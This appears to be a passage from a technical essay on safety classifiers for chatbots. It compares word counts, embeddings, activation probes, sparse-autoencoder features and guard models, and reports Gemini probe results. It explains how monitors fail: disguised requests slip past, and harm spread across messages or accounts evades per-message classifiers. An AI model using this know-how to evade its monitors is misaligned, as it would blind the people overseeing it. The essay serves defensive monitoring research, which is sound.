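Gunjal and colleagues tested a version that relies even more on the grader. A language model reads the answer and its rubric together and gives one rating from 1 to 10, instead of separate verdicts that are added up. This version produced the best results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA over ratings given without a rubric. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control, but potentially brittle. The single rating can reflect unlisted properties and combinations of criteria, but nobody can recompute it from the criteria.

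The ordinary reward model in Mu and colleagues' summed reward also acts as a broad criterion. On requests that the chatbot should refuse, it did not separate ideal refusals from answers with disallowed content, so the rules had to make that distinction. But when the researchers removed this model from the reward for safety-related prompts, the chatbot refused slightly more harmless requests.

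## Safety classifiers with inputs chosen in advance

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable chatbots now routinely run a safety classifier alongside them, because chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some. Safety classifiers differ in the input they receive, and the table lists five kinds of input with the main limit of each.

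| Input | What never reaches the classifier | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words or phrases | Most of the word order, and any word not on the list | Collapse |
| A frozen text embedding | Text beyond the encoder's length limit, and anything the encoder drops | A head too simple for the embedding |
| A model's activations, read by a linear probe | Other layers, and differences that averaging over the text removes | A scoring rule that is too simple |
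| Selected features from a fixed dictionary | Whatever the dictionary fails to capture, and the features not selected | Missing information |
| The full text, read by a fine-tuned model | Facts outside the text | Missing facts, and misleading training data |

A classifier whose only inputs are word counts can't tell "I want to live, not die" from "I want to die, not live". Counting pairs of neighbouring words would separate them, but would still lose most of the information about how distant parts of a text relate. Frozen embeddings seldom represent two different texts identically, but they limit a safety classifier in the same ways they limit a reward model.

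Activations are the vectors that a language model computes for each token at each of its layers. An activation probe takes these vectors as input, and because the monitored model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Designers usually pick one layer and either one token or an average over tokens, and the choice affects accuracy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts. On one dataset, accuracy was 65% when the probe read the last token before the model's answer and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. On another, accuracy was 29% with the last token before the answer and 71% with the user's last token.

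Fine-tuned guard models such as Llama Guard take the text of prompts and answers as input. Training can change all their weights, but they still can't use facts that the text leaves out. Fomin points out that two widely used guard models can't receive descriptions of the tools an AI agent can call, although these descriptions help show whether an instruction is an attack.

### What a dictionary of features discards

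A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. From an activation vector h it computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

where σ sets weak values to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that features can also duplicate or absorb one another. The list works as a fixed dictionary, because a classifier trained on z leaves W and b unchanged. The one Fomin used for an eight-billion-parameter model has 131,072 features.

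Like any feature map, the autoencoder can lose information about its input, even when its reconstruction is good. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1. A dictionary that keeps only the first reproduces 99% of the variance but loses any property that depends on the sign of the second. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is in practice.

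Researchers had reason to expect classifiers trained on dictionary features to work better. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers, some of which match the labels only by chance. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might avoid these chance matches and do better on unfamiliar data, as a short list of features can when labels are scarce.

### Dictionary features against raw activations

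Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, and recorded its activations at the last token. The dictionary probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They also trained five standard types of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

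To imitate how a practitioner would choose, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured it on separate test data. With ample, balanced data, they picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy was slightly lower than when they chose only among the raw methods. Dictionary probes also gave no average benefit when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare or flipped up to half of the labels.

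On eight test sets that differed from the training data, dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. In one task, a single dictionary feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

Reading only the last token might have put the dictionary at a disadvantage. When the researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, dictionary probes won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%. They then gave the raw activations a comparable improvement, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the dictionary probes' share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels had argued in an earlier post that dictionary features were useful for probing, but withdrew the claim after these stronger comparisons.

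Dictionary features did help with a task whose labels were often wrong. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A single feature that responded to ungrammatical text beat logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels, though the two were about equally accurate overall. One feature is too inflexible to learn the labelling mistakes. The researchers had found the errors by looking at this feature, but they also found them using logistic regression on raw activations.

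### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In a 2025 research report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same comparison to a safety task, training probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca, and altered versions of both. In some, the text looked harmful but the task was innocent, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 prompts in the out-of-distribution test came from other datasets and used other alterations.

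A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on one dictionary feature could not fit even the training set. Probes on around 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction ĥ, so the probes were not limited to a few features. The table shows how much AUC these probes lost compared with probes on the raw activations.

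| Prompts | Loss with original dictionary | Loss after further training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the loss was more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. A likely reason is that other features stood in for the missing information as long as they were correlated with it, as length did for support in the two-feature grader. Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary lost almost nothing.

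Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the sparse probes' poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Only the second explanation involves a loss of information. The others concern the scoring rule and the training data.

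Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the report, objected that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise, because the best classifier may need many concepts at once. This is a good objection to the results for probes on 1 to 50 features, but a weaker one to the test on reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the dictionary had reproduced. That test isn't conclusive, though, because a more flexible head on all the features might recover some of what the linear probe on the reconstruction missed.

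The raw probe outperformed the dictionary, but the dictionary also helped improve the raw probe's result. Its features showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes. Otherwise, the raw probe might have learned to treat question marks as a sign of safety.

### Later tests of dictionary features

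Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that such evaluations may underestimate how useful dictionary features are in practice, because they have mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels and test data that differed from the training data, but they created the noise by flipping labels at random, which is a simplified version of the errors in real records.

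Fomin's evaluation changed the data more, leaving a whole dataset out of training in each test. It covered 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.996. On the left-out datasets it scored 0.912, and a probe on dictionary features scored 0.838. The two probes used different layers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because raw activations from both layers performed about equally well.

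The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 is due to the datasets, not the dictionaries. Many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time from dictionary features and 89% from raw activations. In the malicious-prompt probes, between 28% and 44% of the most influential dictionary features were shortcuts whose weight depended on a particular dataset being in the training data.

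Other recent results are mostly similar. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so the concepts were known to be present. Direct probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that dictionary features were as good as raw activations or slightly worse for detecting deception. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new kind of dictionary that clearly outperformed older ones on one benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

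What a dictionary leaves out depends partly on the text used to train it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose dictionaries with ones trained on clinical text and found that the general ones left out more structure that a linear method could still have read. A safety team could therefore reduce the loss by training a dictionary on the kind of conversation it wants to monitor, but in the test on harmful intent this recovered only about a fifth of the loss in reconstruction.

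Where labels exist, the evidence favours raw activations over dictionary features, but dictionary features still have uses that accuracy doesn't measure. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that a sycophancy probe was less accurate on dictionary features but easier to interpret, because a few features carried nearly all the weight. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a dictionary to group safe prompts by their active features, without labelled examples of harm.

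### Telling missing information from a poor classifier

A classifier on dictionary features can do badly because the features lack information, because its scoring rule is too simple or because training went badly. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure these separately for a controller that decides whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. Each response to each request has a loss between 0 and 1. The controller's average loss above the best possible with full information splits into

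information gap + rule gap + fitting gap

The information gap is the extra loss of the best possible rule that uses only the selected features. The rule gap is the further loss from allowing only certain rules, such as linear ones, and the fitting gap is the loss added by imperfect training. If the features take a limited number of values, the information gap is easy to compute exactly. One groups the requests with identical features, finds the response with the lowest average loss in each group, and compares the resulting loss with the loss from choosing the best response to each request separately.

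Two requests were governed by the same policy. One was for help with a meeting and a referral, and the other was for fabricated supporting documents. Both gave the same values for two on/off dictionary features in SmolLM2, a small language model. Assisting with the legitimate request had a loss of 0 and refusing the other had a loss of 0.1, so a controller that did both would have an average loss of 0.05. Because its inputs are identical, the controller must treat the requests alike, and its best option is to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.3125.

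The information gap was 0.1166 with one dictionary and 0.1082 with another across 96 requests in policy areas that the researchers had excluded when fitting the features. The gaps were about 0.035 on an earlier set of 80 requests, which included the fitted areas. The controller also received the text of the relevant policy, so it did not lack instructions.

Two on/off features allow only four combinations, so a large gap isn't surprising, and the result is weak evidence about classifiers that use hundreds of features. Noise in the ratings can also inflate the gap, because choosing the lowest recorded loss for each request is helped more by chance errors in the ratings than choosing for a group. The method is more useful than the numbers, because if the true losses have a positive information gap, neither a better head nor more training can close it.

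With three possible responses, comparing requests two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose one request permits asking or assisting, another permits asking or refusing, and a third permits assisting or refusing. Any two share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable for all three. Li and Shen prove that with m possible responses, the smallest conflicts involve at most m requests, so checking pairs is enough for a classifier that can only accept or reject.

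### Activation probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the ones that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The simplest takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the results:

score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful request contributes 5 and each harmless token contributes −1. A harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 by itself. If the same request appears among 899,900 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.9993, nearly the same as the −1 for the code alone.

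The probe that the researchers selected for further tests scores every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the score of a harmful passage. However, a longer prompt has more stretches that could trigger a false alarm. If a prompt had 900,000 independent stretches, keeping false alarms to 1% of prompts would require an error rate of about one in 90 million per stretch. Real stretches overlap, which makes the requirement less strict, but one variant that took the highest score over all tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

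The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models that read the full text and followed a written instruction to classify it. The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better. The long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set, were mostly code.

| Classifier | Short everyday prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Harmful conversations missed |
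|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, full text | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |
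| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the share of long harmful requests it missed from 88% to 1%. The activations and the form of the probe stayed the same, so neither had prevented it from detecting these requests. However, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, and the selected probe was nearly as accurate when trained only on short prompts.

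Flash Lite, Pro and Flash all read the full text, but Flash Lite still missed over half of the long harmful requests, and Pro missed more of them than the selected probe did. Flash did much better on harmful conversations than any of the probes in the table. It also had the lowest overall error by the researchers' measure, which weights false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

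Because a probe costs little to run, a developer can use it for the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. Combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The tests covered one kind of misuse and included the model's inputs but not its answers. None of the classifiers reliably caught requests disguised to get past them.

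These full-text classifiers were general models following instructions. Fomin compared probes with guard models trained for the task. At the same false-alarm rate, the probes did better on attacks hidden in documents or tool calls. Part of their advantage may come from the input, because the monitored model receives tool descriptions that the guard models can't.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a guard model that classifies text can be moved from one chatbot to another, while an activation probe depends on the internal states of a particular model. If developers fine-tune that model or round its weights, its activations change while the probe's weights stay the same. The probe may then need retraining even though the users' requests haven't changed.

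### Harm spread over several messages

A classifier that judges each message separately can't detect harm that depends on a combination of messages. Suppose a chatbot handles password resets. Some users begin with "I'm Ana" and others with "I'm Ben", and each then asks to reset either Ana's password or Ben's. The request is harmful when the names differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each message appears in harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so a message-level classifier can do no better than chance.

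A classifier that reads both messages together can compare the names, which combining separate message scores doesn't achieve. Flagging a conversation when any message scores too high would also flag harmless conversations. Adding the scores fails too, because whether the names differ is an exclusive-or, which a sum of separate scores can't represent.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters consider the conversation history for this reason. The same argument applies to accounts. If one person divides a harmful project among several accounts, and each conversation could have come from an innocent user, no classifier that reads one conversation at a time can distinguish the project from innocent use. A classifier would need input that links the accounts, which raises questions about privacy and cost.

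An activation probe can use information from everything the monitored model has read, not just from the tokens whose activations it takes as input. When a language model processes "reset Ben's password", its activations can reflect that the user earlier said "I'm Ana". A probe on the last message can therefore detect a conflict with an earlier one, if the earlier message is still in the model's context and the conflict is readable from the activations.

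The harmful conversations in the Gemini tests began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of them and Flash missed 14%. All the classifiers received the whole conversation, so these errors can't come from splitting it into messages. Flash also flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe, so part of the difference in miss rates reflects how readily each classifier flags conversations. The conversations were synthetic, and real ones may be harder or easier to judge.

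The unit also affects what an alarm means. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't show that a monitor for AI agents has identified malicious content. For example, a monitor could separate two sets of recorded runs by their format without being able to tell which step of a run was harmful.

### A fixed list of harms

Some safety classifiers sort text into a list of categories, such as violence or fraud. If a new kind of harm doesn't fit any category, the classifier has no correct label to give, even if its input contains every relevant word. Developers can fix this limit on its outputs by adding a category, labelling examples and training a new head. Adding a category doesn't help if the input lacks the relevant facts. For example, a classifier that sees only one message at a time can't reliably apply a new label for "resetting someone else's password"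 if the message doesn't show whose password it is.

A category can cover a harm and still be too broad to detect it precisely. *GAVEL* (2026) argues that activation probes trained on large topics such as cybercrime produce many false positives, and proposes detecting narrower elements and combining them with explicit rules. A rule might flag A, or B together with C, while allowing C alone. Someone can change the rules without retraining the detectors, but no rule can refer to an element that lacks a detector. The elements are a fixed set of features, and the rules are a handwritten head.

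If a safety policy varies between users, the classifier's input should include it. When a hospital permits questions about lethal doses and a school doesn't, the same question needs different labels in the two places, and a classifier that receives only the question can't give both. Adding the policy text, like adding any feature, can't increase the information gap.

A classifier may receive a policy without applying it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested activation probes and guard models on regulatory compliance and found them responding to a general impression of risk rather than to how a rule relates to its context. A developer can check for this by keeping the request fixed and changing only the policy. If the correct label changes but the score doesn't, the classifier either isn't receiving the policy or hasn't learned to use it.
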